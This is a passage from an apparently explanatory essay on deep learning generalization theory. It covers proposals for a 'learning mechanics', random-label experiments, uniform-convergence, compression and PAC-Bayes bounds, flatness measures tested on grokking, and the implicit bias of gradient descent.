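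The predictor could take the full dataset as input, but this would be clumsy. The CIFAR-10 training photographs contain about 154 million numbers, and the predictor would still have to identify which of their properties matter. Simon and colleagues think that networks may use only a small set of statistics. They ask what those statistics are, whether they differ between networks or between stages of training, and whether researchers could replace a dataset with a simple model that has a few fitted numbers. They also list regularities that many datasets share. Images and sounds have similar power-law spectra (the strength of a pattern falls as a fixed power of its frequency) and structure at many scales. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, another power law. Both text and images seem to be built from parts within parts.

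Statistics of the inputs alone cannot be enough. The two Inception runs used identical photographs, so their inputs had the same spectra and measures of scale, and only the relation between photographs and labels differed. A crude statistic of that relation is the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour in the collection has the same label. With random labels in ten classes it would be about 10%, and with true labels it should be higher. But this statistic would fail on arithmetic, because networks can learn addition tables even though adjacent entries in a row never have the same answer.

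*thoughts on learning mechanics* names the single-index model as the nearest thing to a theory of data that its author knows. It assumes that the output depends on one direction in the space of inputs:

y = g(w · x),

where w · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input and g is some curve. Researchers have shown how the shape of g affects the difficulty of finding w. The model captures the idea that only a few directions in the data matter, but the essay's author has yet to meet a theory of data that he or she finds satisfying. The comments on Chan's review give an idea of what is missing. Writing Ruby code is plainly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from the three loss functions alone.

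### The case that a theory is coming

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect. It would describe how training unfolds, deal mostly in averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions about typical runs instead of guarantees for the worst case. They start from the fact that nothing about training is hidden, so the obstacle is complexity, and they give five kinds of evidence that this complexity can be reduced. Most of these amount to ways of shortening the list of inputs a single predictor would need.

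First, some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep linear network is a stack of layers without the nonlinear steps between them. Its output is a linear function of its input, but training is still complicated because the layers multiply one another. For suitable starting weights and inputs, researchers can solve for the whole course of training. The network learns the strongest correlations between input and output first and weaker ones later, each in its own burst. Researchers can predict the timing and sharpness of these bursts from a few statistics of the data. Nonlinear networks often learn simple patterns first too, but there are no formulas of comparable generality for them.

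Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, much as a gas is easier to describe than a few dozen molecules. Simon and colleagues report a widespread belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one. If the hypothesis is right, the predictor could start from the infinite network and correct for the actual size. They say a benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way would refute the hypothesis.

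The third is that some bulk quantities obey simple laws. One law concerns the curvature of the training loss, and half of it follows from a short calculation. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the loss is (h/2)w² and its slope is hw, so a step of gradient descent gives

new w = (1 − ηh) × old w.

If h exceeds 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and w swings from side to side by ever larger amounts. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. In experiments that compute the gradient over the whole training set, the largest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. The calculation explains why larger values are unstable, but the paper lists why the curvature climbs and how it relates to test error as open questions. The paper gives scaling laws, which relate the final loss to model size, data and computing power, as another example, but acknowledges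 that no theory can reliably derive their exponents in advance.

Fourth, theorists have learned to separate some training settings from one another. Doubling the learning rate and the minibatch size while halving the number of steps often leaves training on nearly the same path. By this rule, a run of 137,000 steps with minibatches of 128 at a learning rate of 0.1 should closely match one of 68,500 steps with minibatches of 256 at 0.2. The predictor then needs fewer independent settings as inputs. A more elaborate result, the maximal update parametrization or μP, states how initial weights and learning rates should change with a network's width. Developers can then tune a small network and use the same settings for a large one, though μP doesn't predict how well the large network will perform.

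The last kind of evidence is that different systems produce similar results. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when data, computing power and training recipe match. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If architecture matters this little, a predictor might need only a coarse description of it. However, the paper cautions that how closely different networks' internal representations agree depends heavily on the measure used.

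Each of the five has support in its own setting. The conclusion that they will grow into one theory rests on an analogy with physics, where solvable cases, limits and empirical laws also came before the theories that unified them. The analogy doesn't show how long unification will take or whether it will succeed. So far, learning mechanics gives complete curves only for simplified networks. For realistic networks it gives scattered constraints, most of them on things other than test error.

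Simon and colleagues also list what the finished theory should be: fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Some of these requirements go beyond what a single predictor needs. A second neural network that had learned to forecast training curves would count as a predictor if its forecasts were accurate and took little compute, but it would be neither fundamental nor intuitive. The requirement to be humble makes the list less demanding in another way. It means that the theory should make clear where it fails, and Simon and colleagues expect it to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". The best-known examples of grokking are small and handcrafted, so learning mechanics could meet its own standards without predicting anything about the runs where generalization is hardest to foresee.

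### Whether such a theory is possible or useful

The paper answers several objections in advance. One is that decades of work have produced no theory, and the paper responds that large-scale deep learning is recent, that experiments are now quick and plentiful, and that other sciences also took decades. Another is that language models are too complicated. The paper argues that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, and gives the transfer of settings between network sizes as an example. It agrees that a theory of data is needed and calls for a theory of learning as well.

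In *Quick Paper Review*, published soon afterwards, Chan judged that the paper makes a stronger case for the existence of some theory than for its breadth or usefulness. He wrote that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is the rules for scaling settings, which he thinks people could have found by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had told him that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. He also objected that the programme does not try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

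A commenter on another of his posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, defended the theorists by comparing them with physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know the fate of the sun. Those physicists had idealized models, a solution for the hydrogen atom, a few limiting cases and some unexplained spectra. None of these explained the sun even approximately, but together they led to theories that did. On this view, dismissing partial theories because each covers so little is a mistake.

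Chan replied that the physicists were further along than that. By the 1930s they knew what the sun was made of, had good reason to think it got its energy from turning hydrogen into helium, and had described two kinds of object that a dying star could become. Deep learning theory has statistical regularities, such as scaling laws, and some limiting cases, but he thought it offered only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks. He compared the older theory of generalization to Lord Kelvin's estimate that the sun was about 20 million years old. Kelvin did not know about nuclear energy, and more work with the same physics could not have corrected him. Chan concluded that anyone proposing a broad theory should be able to point to a comparable new insight, or else to striking experimental results.

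He took back part of the review in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but on rereading the literature he found that it grew out of several years of work by others on very wide networks, and that the work had produced testable predictions that held up in practice. He now recommends that work to mathematically minded newcomers. He kept his doubts about a theory that would explain why overparametrized networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn. He also did not think that the work on wide networks answers the puzzle of random labels.

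The claims Chan retracted bear on whether theory can make progress at all, and the history of μP is good evidence that it can. His remaining claims are close to the question of a single predictor. On that question the two sides differ less than their titles suggest, because Simon and colleagues also regard a general account of nonlinear learning as unsolved. They disagree about how strongly the partial successes indicate that such an account will come. In the comments on his review, Chan raised a more basic doubt, asking why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

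A middle position is that theory will remain a patchwork. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each valid under its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about networks whose features barely change may explain why training succeeds at large width but not how features form. The patchwork could still serve as a single predictor if someone added a rule for choosing which theory applies to a planned run. No such rule follows from the theories, and without one a user has to know in advance which regime the run will fall into, which is often what is in doubt.

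### Whether grokking and double descent are good targets

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that an explanation covering only one oddity, such as grokking or double descent, is worth little more than the solution to a puzzle. They call both phenomena edge cases, which surprise researchers but seldom trouble anyone who trains networks for practical use. As of 2025, they wrote, grokking appeared mainly on small algorithmic datasets and weakened as the dataset grew. Attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings had failed, and researchers who produced it on other kinds of data had usually made the initial weights far too large. Yet 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 used at least one of the phrases "grokking", "double descent" or "lottery ticket" (a third phenomenon, concerning small subnetworks that train as well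 as the whole network).

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider three objections. The first is that some research needs no practical purpose. They answer that most people in this field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that many researchers already study these effects for their wider lessons, but Jeffares and van der Schaar find that published papers seldom show this. The third is that nobody can know in advance which theory will prove useful. They grant that such judgements are noisy, but argue that a noisy estimate is still better than chance and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time.

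Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument counts against theories built for grokking alone. It is much weaker against using grokking to test a general theory, which they recommend. A predictor tested only on ordinary runs could score well by always forecasting that test accuracy will closely follow training accuracy. That forecast fails in grokking and double descent, and the networks involved are small enough to train many times on modest equipment. Jeffares and van der Schaar also want the field to adopt preregistration, in which researchers publish a prediction before they run the experiment. For a proposed predictor, that would mean fixing the formula and announcing the step at which each of a new set of networks will generalize before training them.

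## Measuring the complexity of a trained network

The oldest candidate formulas for predicting generalization are the generalization bounds of statistical learning theory. Each bound is a limit that the generalization gap will exceed only with some small, stated probability. It usually grows with a measure of complexity and shrinks as the number of training examples rises.

### How a generalization bound works

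If someone fixes a classifier before seeing any training data, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error on new data exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²) for n training examples. With 50,000 examples, setting this bound to 5% gives an ε of about 0.0055, or roughly half a percentage point.

Training breaks this guarantee because it chooses the classifier by looking at the data. With many candidates to choose from, some will do better on the training set than they deserve. If there are N candidates, the chance that the gap exceeds ε for any of them is at most N × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of failure, gives

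gap ≤ √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The bound depends on the ratio of the logarithm of the number of candidates to the number of examples. For a million candidates and 50,000 examples, it is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. If each of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 parameters takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, and the bound is about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

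Theorists call this a uniform convergence bound because it holds for all the candidates at once. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are finer measures of the capacity of a class of functions than the number of functions in it. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well the class can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average. Capacity need not follow the parameter count. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension.

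### What random labels rule out

In their 2016 random-label experiments on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also tested a small version of the earlier image network AlexNet and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units each. On ImageNet, they tested the full-size Inception V3. The table gives their results without weight decay, data augmentation or other explicit regularization.

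| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks also fitted their training data in three tests with corrupted images. One test shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, another shuffled each image differently, and the third replaced the images with noise. Networks began to converge sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

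According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, fitting random labels took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones. Regularization did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, the small AlexNet failed to fit them, but the small Inception network and the fully connected networks still did. Inception V3 reached 91% training accuracy on random labels even with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

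A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the network and the training procedure must be at least 90 percentage points to hold for random CIFAR-10 labels, so it is useless for the true labels, where Inception's gap was about 14 points. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for a network that can fit nearly any labelling, and the VC dimension fails for the same reason. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example could change the loss on any example, also does not depend on the actual labels.

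Counting only the functions that training can reach, rather than all those the network could represent, does not yield a good bound either. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable functions were simple enough for one, training error on random labels would have to be close to test error, which is high, but it was near zero. They also set out an argument by Belkin. If 10% of the labels at the source are unpredictable errors, a network that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and test error, however large its training set. A bound for a class of fixed finite capacity shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it cannot apply to that network.

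A measure that uses the data or the trained weights can still avoid these objections, and much of the theoretical work since 2016 has been a search for one.

### Norms and margins

A norm measures the size of the weights. One simple choice is the distance between the trained weights and their initial values. Another is the spectral norm of a layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. The product of the spectral norms of all layers limits how fast the output of a standard network can change as its input changes.

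The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A large margin means little unless the weights are small, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any answer. Bounds therefore combine the two. For a chosen margin γ, they have the form

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + (constant × norms) / (γ√n).

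A smaller norm does not always mean a smaller test error, even in simple models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training set exactly with a kernel method, by solving a system of linear equations, and chose the solution with the smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%.

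In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a worse problem in deep networks, where generalization bounds can grow with more training data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on n MNIST digits, for different values of n, and always stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Two leading bounds that use these quantities therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

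This experiment used minibatches of a single example. The bounds behaved better with larger minibatches, so they do not always grow. But a bound that can rise while the error falls cannot be used to predict the error.

### A case where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better uniform convergence bound could succeed, and considered the tightest one possible. It covers only the functions that the training procedure outputs on datasets from a given source, and it may ignore a small fraction δ of those datasets. They proved that even this bound can be close to 1 when the procedure generalizes almost perfectly.

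Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that carries the signal, which always agrees with the label, +1 or −1. The rest is D numbers of noise, where D is much larger than the number of training examples. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds its input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal parts reinforce one another, but the weights also keep a trace of every example's noise.

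The classifier's score multiplied by the true label is positive when the answer is correct. With the constants in the paper, the signal contributes 4 to this product on a new example, and the noise contributes almost nothing because it is nearly unrelated to the noise in the training set. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new examples. On a training example, the signal also contributes 4, but the noise contributes about 32 because the weights contain a copy of that noise.

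If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels the same, the score on each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one wrong. But the altered dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

The bound could avoid the difficulty only by excluding altered datasets, but every dataset is the altered version of another. If the bound excludes at most a quarter of all datasets, then at least half of them are included along with their altered versions. The bound must therefore cover a classifier whose error is near 0 on new data but 1 on an included dataset, so it must be at least as large as the difference, which is almost 1.

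The same thing happened in a network trained in the usual way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Test error fell as they increased the training set from about 4,000 points to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the new points, although they had the same distribution as ordinary data.

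Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points. The irregularities hardly affect a random test example, but a uniform convergence bound has to allow for them. The proof covers particular constructions, and they acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. But the proof does show that a model, even a linear one, can generalize well without having a good uniform convergence bound.

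### Counting the bits in a network

The bounds so far treat every function in a class alike. One can instead divide the allowed failure probability δ unequally. Before seeing the data, give each function h a share P(h), with shares that add up to at most 1. The earlier calculation then gives

gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If every function gets an equal share of 1/N, the bound reduces to the first formula. With unequal shares, the bound is tight for functions with a large share and loose for the others, and the total number of functions no longer matters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces this bound to McAllester's work in the late 1990s. If a learner's preferences suit the data, it can fit the data with a function that has a large share, and the bound on that function's generalization gap will be small.

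A natural choice is to give larger shares to functions with shorter descriptions. If a code fixed in advance can store the trained network in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term is a small allowance for stating the length. For 50,000 examples, a code of 10,000 bits and a failure probability of 5%, the limit is

√[(6,931 + 18 + 3) / 100,000] ≈ 0.26.

If this network has no training errors, its error on new data is at most 26%, with 95% confidence.

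Random labels almost never allow a short code. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes contains all the information in those labels. Each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the code needs about 166,000 bits and the limit comes to 1.07. The formula separates the two cases, which the earlier measures could not, because the code length depends on what the network learned.

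It is hard to find a short enough code for a real network. With 50,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 only when the code is shorter than about 144,000 bits, which for the small Inception network is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. If compression alters the weights enough to change some of the network's answers, the bound applies to the altered network and not to the original.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester also introduced, reduce the number of bits further by using a distribution Q over acceptable networks instead of a single network h. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q departs from P, the distribution chosen in advance. The reduction is large when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because each weight then doesn't have to be specified precisely.

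### Do existing bounds already explain deep learning?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that these tools already resolve the puzzle and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He says a learner should be able to represent almost anything but prefer simple solutions among those that fit the data. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. He reports that a Gaussian process, another long-established method, also reproduces the results on partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

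The worked example supports part of Wilson's case because code length distinguishes real labels from random ones. Zhang and colleagues had proposed in a later version of their paper that any good measure must do this. Wilson also cites bounds that are informative for actual networks. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for MNIST with its true labels, though the same method gave a vacuous bound for noisy labels. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues showed, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 3,900 bits, or under 500 bytes, to get a bound that low.

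Wilson also reports that larger networks are often easier to compress after training than smaller ones. Recent bounds can therefore tighten as networks grow, which matches the second descent in test error. A bound based on counting parameters would loosen instead.

Wilson extends the case to language models, citing Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025). The basic theorem does not apply directly, because the standard loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on one another. The newer work adapts the theorem, and Wilson reports informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. This is less surprising given the amount of training text. Suppose a model has a billion parameters stored in four bits each, and its training text has a trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent and the loss ran from 0 to 1, the limit on the gap would be about 0.04,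 even without clever compression. Many language models are not overparametrized, as Wilson notes, so their bounds do not explain how a network that could memorize its whole training set generalizes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that appealing to simplicity leaves the explanation incomplete. Classical theory, they say, relates the capacity of a function class to the generalization gap without assuming that the world is simple. A compression bound, by contrast, is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short codes, and their length depends on the chosen coding scheme. It remains to be explained why real datasets and trained networks meet this condition. In reply, Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that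 produces it.

Once someone has a short code that fits the training data, the theorem's guarantee holds for any source of independent examples. But the theorem does not establish whether training will produce a compressible network, which is most of what a forecast for a planned run would have to predict.

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows another limit. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier that has few parameters, generalizes well and has a good bound. They proved that even standard PAC-Bayes methods cannot extend this bound to the original classifier. They suggest that successful bounds for compressed or otherwise modified deep networks may also depend on removing irregularities in the trained network. In such cases, the bound does not fully explain the performance of the network people use.

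Wilson is right that the success of large networks is consistent with the established theorems, and some of the bounds can be used to distinguish learning from memorization. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he leaves grokking out of his main argument because few people think it conflicts with generalization theory. But a theory can be consistent with grokking and still be unable to predict how long generalization will be delayed.

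### Flatness, tested on grokking

A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss. Researchers often measure this by curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The weights of a flat solution can be specified less precisely, so the solution can be described in fewer bits. This links flatness to PAC-Bayes bounds.

Raw curvature is a seriously flawed measure because it can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b, and the correct product is 1. For the squared loss (ab − 1)²/2, the curvature at a solution is b² in the direction of a and a² in the direction of b. With a = b = 1, the total is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the function is the same but the total is about 100. Multiplying each curvature by the square of its own weight removes the discrepancy,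 since a²b² is 1 in both cases. Relative flatness, a measure from 2021, applies a similar correction to one layer of a network. Despite the measure's name, a low value means a flat solution.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to compare relative flatness with neural collapse, another proposed sign of generalization. In neural collapse, a network's internal representations of all training examples in a class cluster around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. The two signs are hard to separate in ordinary training because both tend to appear late and to accompany good generalization. Han, Adilova and colleagues also cite a comparison of measures by Jiang and colleagues (2020) as part of the evidence that flatness often predicts generalization better than norms and margins do.

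A two-layer transformer was trained for a million steps on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The clustering associated with neural collapse began while the network was only memorizing. The relative flatness measure stayed high through that phase and dropped sharply near the point where test accuracy began to rise.

To test whether clustering and flatness cause generalization or only accompany it, the researchers trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that discouraged clustering. Accuracy did not suffer. With a term that pushed the network away from flat solutions, validation accuracy stayed low until they removed the term at epoch 200, then rose steeply. The flatness measure fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. They produced similar delays on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and in two small language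 models.

Their title overstates these results. When they kept the extra term throughout training, the CIFAR-10 network still reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 78% at best and 10% for guessing, so it generalized without being flat by their measure. The ImageNet network reached 38% instead of 43%. The extra term also conflicts with the ordinary loss, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharpness from general interference with training. After removing the term, they used standard regularization to help the networks recover, which may account for part of the rise. In the text, they call relative flatness "potentially" necessary and note that encouraging it beyond its usual level does little to improve accuracy.

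Relative flatness is hard to use for forecasting when a network will generalize, mainly because it improved along with test accuracy and never before it. It would not have predicted generalization while the network was still memorizing. Its scale also varies between tasks. It ended at 313 for the ImageNet network and 1.9 for the CIFAR-10 network, so no fixed value marks the point at which a network will generalize.

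Norms, margins, flatness and code length bear only on whether a network generalizes, not on the step at which test accuracy will rise or how steeply it will do so. All four require the trained weights. Margins and flatness also require the training examples, and a compression bound requires the training error and a code fixed in advance. At best, a compression bound can guarantee the performance of an already trained network.

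## Which solution gradient descent prefers

Many solutions can fit the training data, and compression bounds do not predict which one a training run will reach. Implicit regularization, also called implicit bias, is a training procedure's preference for some of these solutions over others that fit equally well, without any explicit penalty. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that this preference is believed to be a key factor in networks' ability to generalize.

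### Penalty, architecture and optimizer

An explicit penalty, such as weight decay, changes the quantity that training minimizes, so the formula shows which solutions the penalty favors. Theorists have to work out an implicit preference from the path that training takes.

An architecture also favours some functions before any training. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Suppose someone draws weights at random, again and again, until the network fits the training set S. Let P(f) be the probability that a single draw computes the function f, and P(S) the probability that a single draw fits S. For any f that fits S, the search ends at f with probability

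P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

This search has no optimizer, so the solutions it finds depend only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) compare the probability that this search ends at f with the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on minibatches) does. Any difference between the two probabilities comes from the optimizer.

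### The shortest solution in linear regression

The simplest case has a complete proof. Let a model predict w · x, and let the training loss be half the sum of the squared errors. A step of gradient descent is then

new w = w − η × [(w · x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w · xₙ − yₙ)xₙ].

The bracket is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the training inputs after every step. Suppose training converges to a solution w* that fits every example, and let v be any other solution. Both make the same prediction on each training input, so (v − w*) · xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w* is a weighted sum of the xᵢ, (v − w*) · w* is also 0, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

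|v|² = |w*|² + |v − w*|².

So w* has a smaller norm than any other solution. The regression formulas for double descent were derived for this minimum-norm solution, and gradient descent started from zero finds it without a penalty on the norm.

A linear model with one training example, input (1, 2) and output 5, fits it exactly when the weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), with squared lengths of 25, 10 and 5. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves only along the direction (1, 2), and the only solution in that direction is (1, 2). At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and each further step halves the remaining error. An explicit penalty of half the squared length would instead give (0.83, 1.67), with a prediction of 4.17, because it trades some accuracy on the training data for shorter weights.

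The result depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), where the prediction is also 0, gradient descent ends at (3, 1). In general, it ends at the solution nearest to where it began. The proof covers only linear models, but Liu and colleagues saw something similar in ResNet18, where training from prepared weights ended nearby, at a solution that generalized badly.

### The widest margin in classification

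Classifiers usually train with a logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that under gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, from any starting point, this direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for weights of a given length.

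When margins are large, the loss on an example with margin m is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. An example with a margin of 10 has about 148 times as much influence as one with a margin of 15. Training therefore keeps increasing the smallest margins.

The weights converge to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, they are roughly u ln t plus a remainder that typically stays bounded, where u points in that direction. The error in direction therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. The error left after 1,000 steps is not halved until about step one million. A classifier can keep changing its answers on new data long after it has fitted the training set, but this mechanism makes the change gradual. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the analysis to a broad class of deep networks but reached a weaker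 conclusion, that the direction approaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin possible.

### How the starting scale changes the norm

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that gradient descent can minimize different norms in the same linear model. They studied diagonal linear networks, in which each weight is a difference of two squares:

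wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ².

Such a network can represent every linear function, but gradient descent now adjusts the a's and b's. Suppose they all start at the same value, α, so that w starts at zero. With very small steps, each aᵢ and bᵢ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes the growth exponential. For the example above, the weights follow

w₁ = 2α² sinh(s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(2s),

where sinh(s) = (e^s − e^(−s))/2 and s rises from zero until w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. If α is large, s stays small, sinh is nearly a straight line, and w₂ is twice w₁ as before. If α is small, s must become large, and w₂ runs far ahead of w₁.

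| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 5.01 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 5.89 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 6.21 | 2.51 |

As the initialization scale α shrinks, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing that sum tends to set most weights to zero, so a small α, which corresponds to rich training, suits data in which only a few features matter. A large α corresponds to lazy training.

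A smaller initialization also delays learning. The final value of s is about 0.45 for α = 1, 2.7 for α = 0.1 and 5.1 for α = 0.01. For α = 0.01, the prediction is still below 1% of its target when s reaches half its final value.

### When no norm describes the preference

Matrix factorization replaces the single weights with matrices. The model is a table of numbers, W, computed as a product of two or more weight matrices, and training must fill in the table from a few known entries. When the weights start small, gradient descent often finds a table of low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. Low rank and small norm often go together, so theorists conjectured that gradient descent minimizes some norm here too.

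In 2020 Razin and Cohen constructed a case in which minimizing the norm conflicts with minimizing the rank. The top row of their table is (x, 1), with x unknown, and the bottom row is (1, 0). The determinant is x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every x, so no choice of x gives a table of rank one. But as x grows, the distance to the nearest rank-one table shrinks, from 1 at x = 0 to about 0.1 at x = 10, while every norm grows without limit.

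Razin and Cohen proved that gradient descent can make the missing entry x grow without bound. With very small steps and suitably balanced starting matrices, the determinant of the product never changes sign. It is positive at first for about half of random starts. In those cases, once training brings the three known entries to within 0.01 of their targets, x times the bottom-right entry must exceed 0.99² to keep the determinant positive. The bottom-right entry is then at most 0.01 in size, so x must be larger than 98 in size. As the fit improves, x has to keep growing, so training increases every norm of the product while bringing it closer to rank one.

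Rank describes this example better than any norm does. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) likewise summarizes several results on linear networks as a preference for low-rank approximations. But these networks have no nonlinear steps, and a low-rank table has no obvious counterpart in a deep image classifier.

### What a finite step size adds

Most of these proofs assume very small steps. Larger steps also affect which solution gradient descent reaches, because it cannot settle where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The discussion of flatness used a two-weight network that multiplies its input by a and then b. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so this network can settle at a = b = 1, where the curvature is 2, but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1, where it is about 100.

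When the curvature passes the limit, the weights swing from side to side across a valley in the loss. Let z be their displacement in the steepest direction. It averages to about zero, but z² does not. Expanding the gradient to second order and averaging over the swings gives

average gradient ≈ slope of loss + ½ × (average of z²) × slope of curvature.

The second term is the gradient of a penalty on curvature. It pushes the weights towards flatter regions until the curvature returns to about 2/η, and then the swings stop growing. The step size η therefore limits the curvature, but training does not necessarily find the flattest solution.

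In 2024 Jeremy Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues used this kind of averaging to derive central flows, equations for the smoothed path of training at the edge of stability (where curvature stays near 2/η). The equations closely matched the training of several real networks. They explain how training limits curvature, but solving them takes at least as much computation as training, so they do not provide a single predictor of generalization.

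Lower curvature does not always improve generalization. In the two-weight network, every solution computes the same function, so the ceiling on curvature does not affect predictions on new data. According to Louis's slides, smaller minibatches lead to flatter solutions and raise test performance by up to about 5%, but these effects can disappear when researchers also adjust the learning rate.

### Random search without gradients

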